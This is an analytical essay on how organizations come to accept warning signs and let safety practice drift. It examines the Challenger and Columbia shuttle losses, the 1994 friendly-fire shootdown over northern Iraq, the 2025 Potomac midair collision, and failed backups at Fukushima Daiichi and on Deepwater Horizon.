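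According to Mulloy's testimony, the primary rings had sealed despite their erosion until 51-B, so the secondary rings, which were the fallback, had not had to take over on those flights. The narrator of Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, however, credits the secondary ring with stopping the gas each time. On 51-B a secondary ring in a nozzle joint did take over, and it worked, with 0.032 inch of erosion. Thiokol's engineers believed that a nozzle joint's secondary ring would seal but that a field joint's might not. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote in July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint would be "a jump ball".

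By then Thiokol had run a bench test of how well an O-ring could follow the metal as a joint opened, which was the nearest thing to a proof test of the secondary, or backup, ring. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In August the company told Marshall that the secondary ring would work for the first 0.17 second after ignition, would be less reliable until 0.33 second, and would then have only a slight chance of sealing. That same month, Thiokol and Marshall managers still advised headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly while they looked for a better seal. When Challenger launched the following January, the temperature at the joint was 31°F.

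### Foam becomes a maintenance problem

NASA lost Columbia on February 1, 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank near one of the struts that held the orbiter (the "bipod"). According to the board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause of the loss was the hole this foam made in the front edge of the left wing. Columbia is evidence about how organizations come to accept a warning, but it adds no direct evidence about backups, because the foam was not a backup for anything.

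As with the O-rings, the designers had ruled the problem out, since the specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris. But engineers had expected launch and re-entry to damage the orbiter's fragile heat-resistant tiles, and before the first flight NASA had already budgeted for replacing them. When foam chipped the tiles on that flight, NASA treated the damage as a maintenance issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of increasingly worried memos like those Ray, Boisjoly and others had written about the O-rings. Staff had classified the foam damage as routine from the start, so they had less to normalize later.

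NASA also had a poor idea of how often bipod foam came off. During the investigation, The Washington Times (2003) reported that it had done so on at least seven of the 70 launches caught on camera, out of 113 launches in all. The week before, NASA's administrator had said that such foam was known to have hit a shuttle four times.

After Challenger, NASA began labeling problems "in-family" or "out-of-family" to make sure that serious ones got attention. An in-family problem fell within the agency's engineering experience. The labels were a reasonable way to sort hundreds of reports, but they turned the habit of judging each flight by earlier ones into official procedure. Any hazard that the shuttle had survived often enough would count as in-family and, by design, get less attention.

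In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a large piece of bipod foam hit and damaged part of a booster. It was the first known loss of bipod foam in ten years. Managers had classified each earlier case as an "in-flight anomaly", but they made this one an "action" item, which ranked lower. They set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then moved it to after the flight that turned out to be Columbia's last. Nobody tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board links the decision to keep flying to a deadline for delivering a section of the International Space Station.

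Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia launched and asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras. Managers refused. Because earlier reviews had found foam safe, the engineers had to prove that it was dangerous, and they could not do so without the pictures. The contractor's analysts used a model to estimate the damage from an impact 400 times outside the model's tested range. Managers also assumed, without looking into it, that nothing could save the crew if the wing was badly damaged. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described a fallback, a rescue and repair effort that might have brought the astronauts home.

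The board found that several of the reforms NASA made after Challenger had not lasted. The agency had strengthened its trend analysis and hired more safety staff, then cut the staff and passed more of their work to contractors. NASA had never fully carried out other reforms. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with authority over all of the agency's safety work, but each center kept its own safety organization, funded by the programs it was supposed to check. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, another chapter of the board's report, describes safety staff who often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

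The shuttle had flown 87 missions since Challenger without a major accident. Vaughan argues that this record made the cuts look legitimate, because a shuttle that flew safely seemed to need less spending on safety. The claim is plausible, but budgets were shrinking, and NASA might have made the cuts anyway. The board adds that the reforms themselves made people confident. Many at NASA believed the agency had changed too much since 1986 to make the same mistake.

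### Managers, rules and schedules

The Rogers Commission blamed the Challenger disaster mainly on management. In its chapter on the launch decision, the commission calls it "highly unlikely" that the people who approved the launch would have approved it if they had known all the facts. They did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. They also did not know that Thiokol's engineers had advised the night before against launching below 53°F, or that the company's managers had overruled them. On this view, managers in the middle had the information but failed to pass it on.

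Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's layers obscure how serious a problem is. She thinks this happened without anyone needing to hide anything. Senior officials depended on project teams for their analysis, and each level of review shortened what it received. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's 18-page briefing on the O-rings reached the top-level review as a single chart. The chart left out temperature and described the risk as acceptable partly because of redundancy, although NASA had stopped rating the O-rings as redundant more than two years earlier.

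A briefing in August 1985 helps to separate the two explanations. Thiokol and Marshall managers gave headquarters a full history of the erosion, which the Rogers Commission judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch. If the problem had been missing information, the briefing should have stopped the flights, but NASA flew five more missions and then launched Challenger. This favors Vaughan's explanation, although nobody had yet raised the effect of cold at the top-level reviews, and headquarters might have acted differently in January if it had known about it.

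Vaughan's claim that NASA's people followed the rules is truer of the rules for accepting a risk than of the rules for reporting it. The 1983 waiver and the formal acceptances of erosion were legitimate procedures. But NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's managers in Houston, and it did not. Five days before Challenger flew, staff at Marshall marked the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had proposed the closure, did so while his team was still looking for a fix. He told the commission that he did it "because I was asked to".

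Not everyone at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal, either, so Vaughan's theory describes the official position better than it describes what every engineer thought. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report on the O-ring team's progress with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint. When asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

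A simpler explanation is that production pressure led NASA to fly with known faults, because it had a schedule to keep and little money. Both cases offer good evidence of this pressure, including the waiver a week before a launch and the deadline postponed until after Columbia's flight. Yet NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, to repair faults it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The schedule was the same for every part, so it cannot by itself explain why the agency grounded the shuttle for some faults and flew with others. Managers' beliefs about each risk must also have mattered. Vaughan argues that budgets and deadlines shaped those beliefs. Combining the two explanations this way is reasonable, but it makes her theory hard to test against one based on pressure alone.

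*The Challenger Accident*, in NASA's history of its own Marshall center, argues that the Rogers Commission "oversimplified complex events" and that investigators used hindsight to pick out the warnings while ignoring the many tests that went well. It attributes the disaster to a mistaken judgment rather than a gradual acceptance of risk: managers studied the joint and honestly concluded that it was safe, but were wrong, partly because NASA had saved money by running fewer tests than it had for earlier rockets. Since NASA published the history, it may be too kind to the center. But according to its chronology, Marshall's managers had accepted the secondary ring as a working backup by 1980, before the shuttle had flown, so successful flights cannot have created that belief. At most, they helped managers keep it despite the tests of 1982 and the damage of 1984 and 1985.

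These accounts also depend partly on one another. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that Vaughan drew on the Rogers Commission's report and 160 interviews conducted for it, as well as her own interviews. The references in Vaughan's later account show that she wrote the chapter in which the Columbia board compares the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent support.

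### The Russian roulette argument

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, called flying with eroded O-rings "a kind of Russian roulette". The shuttle flies with the damage and nothing happens, so people decide the risk is lower than they thought and relax their standards for the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison can be made only in hindsight. Someone playing roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's staff assessed one launch at a time and sincerely thought each was safe.

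The reply is fair as an account of what people believed, but it doesn't answer Feynman's main point, which was that past success doesn't show the next flight is safe. Someone who loads one round into a six-shooter and spins the cylinder before each pull has about a 40 percent chance of surviving five pulls, and the sixth is as dangerous as the first. Sincerely believing the gun was empty wouldn't change those odds. Nobody needed hindsight to see the flaw, since Ray and Miller had objected to the joint by 1979 and the 1980 committee had asked for a test that would have checked it.

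The roulette comparison exaggerates in one way. A roulette player knows the odds, but NASA did not know the chance that a joint would fail, so each safe flight was slight evidence that the chance was small. The calculation for the first 24 flights showed that this evidence was much weaker than managers supposed. It also came from flights in milder weather, and nearly all of it concerned the primary ring. Some of these flights were near misses, and experiments can test whether people generally treat near misses as reassurance.

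### What two disasters leave out

Investigators studied these decisions because two crews died. Shuttle flights regularly turned up unexpected faults in many parts, and reviewers accepted large numbers of them. Suppose, for illustration, that they accepted a thousand faults in the way they accepted O-ring erosion, and that two of these destroyed a shuttle. Normalization would then have preceded both disasters but done no harm in the other 998 cases. The dated documents make it hard to dispute that an organization can drift from its original standard in plain view of its own reviewers, but these two histories cannot show how often this happens or how much it raises the risk of an accident.

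The similarity between the cases confirms less than it seems to, because both involve the same agency, vehicle and kind of review. Vaughan notes that researchers know little about organizations that began to accept warning signs and then reversed course. NASA's decisions to stop flying because of other faults offer a partial comparison, but it is slightly circular, since those were by definition the faults its engineers already took seriously.

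The commission found a similar gap in the analysis from the night before Challenger's launch. The managers looked at how temperature related to O-ring damage, but they considered only the flights that had damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the commission added the flights without damage, it was clear that damage was more common at lower temperatures. The O-rings had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. To learn whether accepting warning signs leads to accidents, researchers would likewise have to count the organizations that accepted them for years without an accident.

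## Practical drift: how daily work departs from written procedures

NASA's reviewers formally accepted the O-ring damage, but practical drift can happen without such a decision. Scott Snook developed the idea from a 1994 accident in which American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters in clear weather, while nearly all the equipment was working.

### The shootdown over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect Kurdish refugees and the people bringing them aid. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried staff to towns inside it. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar plane, tracked both. The operation went more than three years without an accident.

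In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein reconstructs the morning of April 14, 1994. Two Black Hawks crossed from Turkey at 6:12, told the AWACS they had entered, and landed six minutes later at Zakhu. At 6:54 they took off again and flew much deeper into the zone than usual, to introduce a new commander to United Nations and Kurdish representatives. Two F-15 fighters entered at 7:20, and neither pilot knew that any Army helicopters were there. Two minutes later the lead pilot reported a slow, low radar contact. Both pilots queried it electronically and got no friendly answer. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq used. At 7:30 the F-15s fired, killing all 26 people aboard the helicopters.

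Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that an official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. The table uses both accounts to show six safeguards that should have protected the helicopters. Some of the reasons in the last column are inferences.

| Safeguard | Written rule | Usual practice | Why it had done no harm |
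|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter sweep | Fighters check the zone for Iraqi aircraft before anyone else enters | Helicopters flew to Zakhu first, even on days without fighters | Zakhu was close to the border |
| Daily flight list | Headquarters lists each flight's time, codes and radio frequency | Helicopters appeared only as flying "as required", and the fighter pilots' summary left them out | F-15s flew high and rarely met helicopters |
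| Shared radio frequency | Everyone in the zone uses one frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for the trip in | An AWACS controller could still talk to them |
| Electronic identification | Everyone switches to a common code on entering Iraq | Helicopters kept their code for Turkey | Fighters had locked their radar onto helicopters but never fired |
| AWACS tracking | A second controller takes over aircraft that enter the zone | The first controller kept the helicopters | They usually stayed near the border and soon left |
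| Rules for opening fire | Pilots allow for doubts about identity, defectors and aircraft in distress | Briefings reduced the rules to a simpler form | Other checks usually told pilots who was friendly |

Several of the six safeguards worked in practice only because helicopters stayed near the border, so one longer trip weakened several at once. The first controller still thought the Black Hawks were near the border. Their pilots had given their destination as "LIMA", a code name he did not recognize or look up. Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar, and the symbol marking them disappeared from the AWACS screens. If each safeguard had instead failed independently on one flight in ten, all six would have failed together once in a million flights.

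The AWACS crew were working together for the first time. Two experienced instructors were on board to tell them how people really did things in the zone, but one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and nap.

Not all of the failures came from drift. The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks lacked. Even on the correct frequency, the pilots could have spoken to each other only if the F-15s had switched modes, and the F-15 pilots' instructions did not tell them to do that for Black Hawks. The lead pilot also queried the helicopters electronically, using two kinds of signal. Eflein blames the helicopters' settings for the lack of a friendly answer to either, but Leveson and colleagues cite an Air Force analysis which found that the second should have worked whatever code the helicopters were using. Nobody has fully explained why the second signal got a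 friendly answer for only one second.

There were also warnings during those three years. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the accident. A week before the shootdown, officers held a safety meeting about poor flight discipline among the fighter pilots, which had led to close calls.

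### From tight rules to loose practice

In an undergraduate psychology thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, Bisbey (2014) describes Snook's model as a four-stage cycle. The stages differ in how much the units of an organization depend on one another at the time, and in whether people base their actions on the rules or on the task in front of them.

Planners first write rules for the worst case, when every unit depends on the others. They tend to include too much, because nobody wants the blame for an accident that a stricter rule would have prevented. People then follow these rules on ordinary days, when the units hardly depend on one another and many of the steps seem pointless. This stage is unstable because people keep having reasons to skip steps.

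In the third stage, each unit adapts the rules to its own job. This stage can last for years because the adapted practice suits the usual conditions and every day without an incident strengthens the habit. New members learn the adapted practice as the normal way to work.

Finally, something unusual happens and the units depend on one another again. Each follows its own local practice but assumes that the others still follow the rules. The F-15 pilots assumed that a friendly aircraft would be on their list and would answer their query. The helicopter pilots had reported to the AWACS and assumed that its crew would pass the report on to other aircraft, as it normally did. Either assumption would have been safe if the other units had been following the written procedures. After the accident, the organization usually adds more rules, which widens the gap between procedure and ordinary work and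 starts the cycle again.

The theory of practical drift covers more than rule-breaking because it includes people's mistaken beliefs about what others are doing. A helicopter pilot who keeps the wrong code takes a small risk if the fighter pilots know about it and a large one if they don't. Each unit can see its own shortcuts but not everyone else's, so all of them can think the system is safer than it is.

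### A procedure nobody has used

Snook's crews were flying every day, but an emergency procedure that nobody uses can also drift, in a slightly different way. A chemical plant, for example, might have a procedure for a toxic gas leak that it has not needed for nine years. Under the procedure, the control-room operator sounds the alarm, and a technician closes a valve by hand. The guard at the gate gives the sign-in sheet to the shift supervisor, who checks that everyone has got out.

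Over the nine years, the technician takes on a second site and spends some nights there. The guard replaces the sign-in sheet with electronic badges, which contractors don't carry. Both changes make ordinary work easier. Then gas leaks one night. The operator assumes the technician is closing the valve. The supervisor checks the badge list and concludes that everyone is out, but two contractors are still inside.

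Here, the procedure went unused while people's other duties changed around it, so the drift did not come from people tiring of the procedure and shortening it. This makes the drift harder to spot than in Snook's case, since an auditor would find no skipped steps.

Small changes also add up quickly. Suppose each of the four people has a 5 percent chance per year of changing something that breaks their part of the procedure. After nine years, any one part has a 63 percent chance of still working, but the chance that all four do is only 16 percent. Testing the parts separately can miss the problem, because the guard can still print an accurate list of badges and the technician can still close the valve when he is there. A proof test has to involve all four people together, at night as well as by day.

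### Leveson's rival account

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies system safety, reads the shootdown differently. In her model, each level of an organization must keep the level below it within safe limits, which requires accurate information, and accidents happen when this control is inadequate. She expects local adaptation and places the failure with those who should have noticed it and judged whether it was safe.

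Leveson and colleagues look mainly at what happened in the chain of command above the pilots. In September 1991 the operation changed, and headquarters abolished the post that had linked the Army helicopters with the Air Force. Nobody replaced the post or updated the written plan. The helicopter and fighter units had separate chains of command that met only near the top. For three or four months before the accident, nobody from the helicopter detachment attended the weekly scheduling meeting.

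The commander of the whole operation thought, with some reason, that coordination was working. He flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 squadron's briefings. But that squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 pilots never flew low, so their squadron's leader had not made that effort. The commander had also asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but a superior had told him that none could be spared.

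The two accounts disagree about why the first controller did not hand the helicopters over to the second. Snook attributes this to a broken computer terminal, which kept the two controllers from sitting together. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Snook also thinks the pilots' training had made a fast attack almost automatic. Leveson and colleagues are more cautious about the pilots' motives, since the pilots were facing possible charges of negligent homicide and their explanations changed significantly within a week.

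Leveson's account fits the six safeguards better in one respect. Drift is clearest in two of them, the identification code and the simplified rules for opening fire. The helicopters had an official exception to the fighter sweep, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The commander testified that staff had presented the choice of radio frequency to him as a safety measure. No written procedure existed for handing helicopters from one controller to another. In these last three cases, people had followed an instruction or filled a gap, but nobody had checked how the arrangements worked together.

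Snook's model better explains why the gaps stayed hidden. Leveson and colleagues accept much of this explanation, since they write that local adaptations had masked the problems for three years. The two accounts differ mainly over the remedy. Snook's suggests simpler rules and joint practice, while Leveson's suggests regular checks on what each unit is really doing.

Eflein offers a third explanation, that the written rules were too permissive. Pilots could destroy an Iraqi military aircraft in the zone simply because it was Iraqi. Both pilots later testified that they had not considered the helicopters a threat. A rule that required a hostile act, or clear signs of one, would have protected the Black Hawks even after every attempt to identify them had failed. Eflein says the pilots did not need clearance from the AWACS, but Leveson and colleagues say the rules required the lead pilot to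 report to an officer aboard it and wait for approval.

### Two related models

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or an accident happens. Managers push work away from the financial boundary and staff push it away from the workload boundary, so the combined pressure moves it towards an accident. People feel high costs and hard work every day, but they may not know where the boundary of safe operation is until they cross it. When there are several layers of protection, how close one unit is to that boundary also depends on which protections the other units have given up.

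In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason described a trade-off between production and protection. After an accident, an organization spends more on protection. As years pass without another, it uses the safety it has gained to produce more, for example by running faster or with fewer staff. Protection declines until another accident prompts the organization to restore it, or a much worse one destroys the organization.

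The models predict different things. If Reason is right, spending on protection should fall as time passes since the last serious accident and jump after the next. If Rasmussen is right, safety margins should shrink fastest where money and staff are shortest, even in a single unit that does the same job every day. If Snook is right, the danger lies where units meet and should grow with the time since they last had to work closely together. An organization with plenty of money and time should drift little under Rasmussen's model but could still drift a good deal under Snook's.

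The shootdown gives each explanation some support. Keeping the helicopters with one controller saved the AWACS crews two handovers per trip, the kind of saving Rasmussen had in mind. The crew had also done only one of the two required simulator sessions together, at a time when the military was shrinking and had more missions to fly. The missed session is weak evidence for Reason's explanation. It fits his account of eroding protection, but the cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and nothing shows that the quiet record over Iraq prompted them.

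### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was approaching runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed beneath the jet's approach and had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

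Controllers would normally have had to keep the two aircraft one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The exception is visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, with no minimum distance. This method might serve as a last defense elsewhere, but at this airport it had become the main way of separating helicopters from airplanes in good weather. Applying the standard distances would often have meant holding helicopters back or sending airplanes around for another approach. The NTSB describes a "gradual normalization" of relying on visual separation.

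The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he could see the jet, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it among several sets of lights in the dark. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, presented its analysis to Congress. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how visual separation had worked so often that controllers expected it to, which made exceptions harder to notice. The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, with as many as 12 aircraft on his frequency. An automatic alarm sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. In an earlier study that Homendy cites, expert tower controllers' average times to detect something abnormal ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

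Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters at the airport. By coincidence, radar data also show 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial airplane and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In that same period, which had 944,179 takeoffs and landings, they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. These counts include cases in which a pilot was properly using visual separation, so not every one was a near miss.

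Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules required a review of the helicopter routes every year, but the FAA could not give investigators any documents showing that these reviews had taken place. In *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C*, an NPR story carried by the local station KIOS, Homendy said the arrangement left 75 feet between helicopters and airplanes "at best".

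After a near collision in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33, according to former members, though the NTSB found no paperwork for the request. In 2022 the group proposed marking three danger spots on the helicopter chart, including the site of the later collision. The FAA's chart office declined because its specification reserved such markings for hazards on the ground.

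Many Army pilots wrongly believed that staying under 200 feet on Route 4 kept them clear of landing airplanes, and their experience encouraged this belief. One pilot had flown the route about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights, and each time the tower had told him to wait. No written procedure required controllers to hold helicopters. Controllers did so when they judged it necessary, but pilots thought the route itself protected them. On the night of the accident, the controller did not hold the helicopter, which was at about 278 feet when it hit the jet. In a sample of 523 helicopter flights through that part of the route, 49 percent exceeded the 200-foot limit at some point.

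Investigators also found a latent failure in the helicopter's transmitter, which could broadcast its position to other aircraft. The NTSB found that the main setting was on, although CNN describes the transmitter as turned off. The agency traced the fault to internal settings that were probably wrong from the day the Army installed the transmitter in April 2023. The check after installation should have caught this, and the Army had no routine for checking again. The fault did not cause the collision, and the jet could not have received the signal anyway.

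Snook's model explains the pilots' and controllers' different beliefs about the route, and perhaps the lapsed reviews. It explains less well the use of visual separation, which the rules allowed, and the position of the route, which had run close to the runway's approach since the FAA first charted it in 1986. The repeated warnings resemble the cycle that Vaughan found at NASA. Rasmussen's pressure towards efficiency is the easiest to document. Airline traffic handled by the tower grew from about 175,000 operations in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024. When managers at the regional radar center asked in 2023 for fewer arrivals per hour, the request failed because, one of them said, it was "too political".

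### Recognizing drift before an accident

Bisbey notes that researchers had so far gathered evidence on practical drift only after accidents, so, as with the shuttle, nobody knows how many organizations drifted without harm. If careful inspectors would find drift in 95 of every 100 organizations about to have a disaster, and in 90 of every 100 others, then finding it should raise their estimate of the odds of a disaster by only about 6 percent.

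The Washington data show how hard it can be to identify the dangerous place in advance. Cockpit systems that order pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision went off 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th out of 257, so a regulator using this measure would have looked elsewhere first. It is a poor measure of this hazard because the systems don't give such orders close to the ground, where Route 4 crossed the approach. The Army's own database listed no near misses for the area.

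The controllers identified the danger spot on Route 4 from data on close encounters more than two years before the collision, so hindsight does not account for everything. They also identified two other spots, where no collision followed, so this could be called a good forecast or one success in three. It is still better evidence than a pattern found only after the accident.

Another objection is that departing from procedure often makes work safer. The F-16 squadron leader who obtained the helicopters' schedules did more than anyone had asked of him, as did the controllers who held helicopters away from runway 33. Written procedures can also be wrong. Baron cites research by NASA's Barbara Kanki and colleagues that attributed 44 to 73 percent of aircraft maintenance errors to errors in documents.

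Baron also describes two crashes in 2003 that each involved a Beechcraft 1900D and a mistake in maintaining the controls for its elevator, which raises and lowers the nose. In one, a drawing in the manual showed a part the wrong way round, and work that matched it reversed the trim control. Both people on board died. In the other, a mechanic skipped steps that he thought unnecessary. The airplane was also overloaded, and all 21 people on board died. In both cases, a test of the controls afterwards would have revealed the mistake. Because following the manual contributed to one crash and departing from it contributed to the other, counting departures from procedure is a bad way to measure danger unless somebody also checks what each one does.

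The most damaging objection is that these theories can explain any accident. If people broke the rules, an analyst can blame drift, and if they followed them, the analyst can say the organization had normalized the danger or failed to control it. Even if no accident has happened, the analyst can say the organization may be on its way to one. Leveson's account is open to the same objection, because almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight.

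Snook's model can avoid this if someone states its predictions beforehand. Researchers could visit many similar organizations, record where each unit's practice differs from what the other units believe about it, and then run surprise exercises that require the units to work together. If Snook is right, the exercises should fail mostly at those mismatches, and more often where the units have gone longest without a joint exercise. If failures were just as common where everyone's beliefs were accurate, that would count against the model. Researchers could run this test without waiting for a disaster. In the Iraqi case, an inspector could have begun by comparing the helicopters' schedule with the sheet the F-15 pilots carried on their knees.

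## Backups that failed when first needed

Emergency equipment can sit unused for years without anyone learning its condition, unlike the radio frequencies and flight lists over Iraq, which were used every day. Sometimes the first good evidence comes from an investigation after an emergency, as it did for a cooling system at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 and a blowout preventer in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. When the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in 2025, engineers had to restart them from nothing, a fallback that failed in places but worked overall.

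### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat long after it shuts down. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, one fallback for removing this heat was the isolation condenser, which needs no pumps. Steam from the reactor rises into pipes that run through a tank of cool water, where it condenses. The condensed water flows back to the reactor by gravity, while the water in the tank slowly boils and its steam vents outdoors. Unit 1 had two of these loops, each with four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the sealed vessel around the reactor) and two outside. In each loop, operators left three valves open and used the fourth to start and stop the flow.

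Japan's official inquiry reconstructs the afternoon of March 11, 2011, in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. (TEPCO is the company that ran the plant.) An earthquake at 14:46 cut off outside power, and the Unit 1 reactor shut down. Six minutes later, rising pressure automatically started both loops of the unit's condenser. The loops cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them after about 11 minutes to stay within a limit of 55°C an hour. The operators then ran one loop on and off to hold the pressure steady. By the time the tsunami knocked out Unit 1's generators at about 15:37, the condenser had worked well through 45 minutes of real use. The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, expected it to keep cooling the reactor even if the waves wrecked the seawater pumps.

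The flood also cut off the battery power, which probably closed the condenser's valves. A broken pipe would have released radioactive steam, so each loop had a circuit to detect a break. If the steady current in this circuit stopped, motors closed every open valve on the loop. A broken pipe would stop the current, but so would a loss of battery power. In October 2011, inspectors found that a valve the operators had left open was fully closed, which supports this explanation.

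Another possible explanation was that the earthquake had already broken the pipes. The inquiry considered this very unlikely, because the detection circuit would then have kept the loops from starting, and because the reactor's pressure rose and fell as the operators worked the valve.

Engineers call this kind of arrangement a failsafe. It protected against a leak, but for as long as the plant had the circuit, a loss of battery power could shut off the cooling. The fallback had never worked for that kind of demand. Running the condenser with the power on, however often, could not reveal the fault. A proof test would have had to cut the circuit's battery supply while the valves were open.

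After the flood, the lamps that showed the valves' positions were out. The operators could not remember whether they had left the control valve open or closed, though the pressure record suggests it was closed. They had not yet realized that the failsafe closed all the valves when the power failed. They read the emergency procedures by flashlight, but this backup failed for much the same reason as the condenser. The procedures assumed that the instruments and control panel worked, and did not cover a loss of all power, including batteries.

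Takinami describes events from the control room, using oral history interviews with Ikuo Izawa, the shift supervisor. In this account, the operators doubted that the condenser was running. They listened for its characteristic noise and tried to see whether steam was coming out. Takinami concludes that these checks could not have saved the condenser, because nobody could work the valves inside the containment by hand. In this view, the designers had underestimated how much the system might need human help.

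The two accounts are compatible on what the operators knew, since people can suspect that a machine has stopped without knowing why, but they suggest different remedies. If recovery was impossible, better training would not have restarted the condenser, but it could still have helped, because operators who knew about the failsafe would have had reason to assume at once that Unit 1 had lost its cooling and to make getting water into it the first priority. The claim that recovery was impossible depends on the inner valves having closed, and the valve that inspectors found closed in October was an outer one. Izawa's account is also one man's memory of his own decisions, whereas the inquiry questioned many of the people involved and compared their answers with logbooks and plant data.

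The condenser is mainly an example of the first of the four ways to lose a fallback, a fault built in from the start. It may also be an example of lost skill, but only if someone had once taught the operators about the failsafe.

### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that the drilling company Transocean operated for BP. Eleven people died. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it, but staff of both companies had misread a test and thought the seal was sound. The only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that the crew could close around the drill pipe or across the well.

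The preventer was itself a fallback, and it had its own backup. The crew normally closed the preventer by pressing buttons on the rig, but an explosion could cut the cables and the hydraulic line. If that happened, an automatic system called the "deadman" was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and seal the well. The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, each with two computers, and any one of the four should have been enough.

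For *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2014) examined the recovered blowout preventer and ran its own tests on a similar valve. The table shows the main hidden weaknesses it found.

| Weakness | Effect in an emergency | Why routine tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, loose and crossed wires in the blue pod | Drained the battery that the pod needed to open its valves | No rule or industry practice called for testing the deadman |
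| Two coils on a yellow-pod valve wired to oppose each other | Valve stays closed if both computers send the command | Weekly tests closed the ram through a different, low-pressure valve |
| A failing 9-volt battery in the yellow pod | One of the pod's computers sends no command | The crew had no way to monitor the batteries |
| Blades not rated for the 6⅝-inch pipe used for most of the drilling | Ram might not cut the pipe | Cutting pipe can damage the blades, so crews tested them on an open hole |

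The blue pod was useless on the night of the explosion. The yellow pod probably worked, but only because it had two faults. Two of its coils opposed each other, but a weak battery had put one computer out of action, so only one coil received power and the valve opened. The CSB said in its announcement, *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*, that the failures "fortuitously cancelled each other out". If somebody had replaced only the weak battery, the deadman would probably not have worked.

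The wiring faults are the clearest latent failures in this case, but they probably did not cause the spill. In the board's reconstruction, the crew sealed the well about two minutes before the explosion by closing a pipe ram, which grips the pipe without cutting it. This created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, which made it buckle. When the deadman closed the shear ram, part of the pipe lay outside the blades. The ram punctured the pipe but could not close fully, and the well began to flow again. The board cannot rule out some earlier theories that contradict its account. The ram could instead have first closed on April 22, when responders triggered it with a remotely operated vehicle. In that case, the deadman had failed and the wiring faults matter much more.

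People had known for years that deadman systems were hard to check. According to a 2003 study for the American offshore regulator, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed". The regulator did not then require rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman system. Also in 2003, Transocean assessed the rig's hazards, listed a failed component in the blowout preventer among them, and approved the existing controls as adequate.

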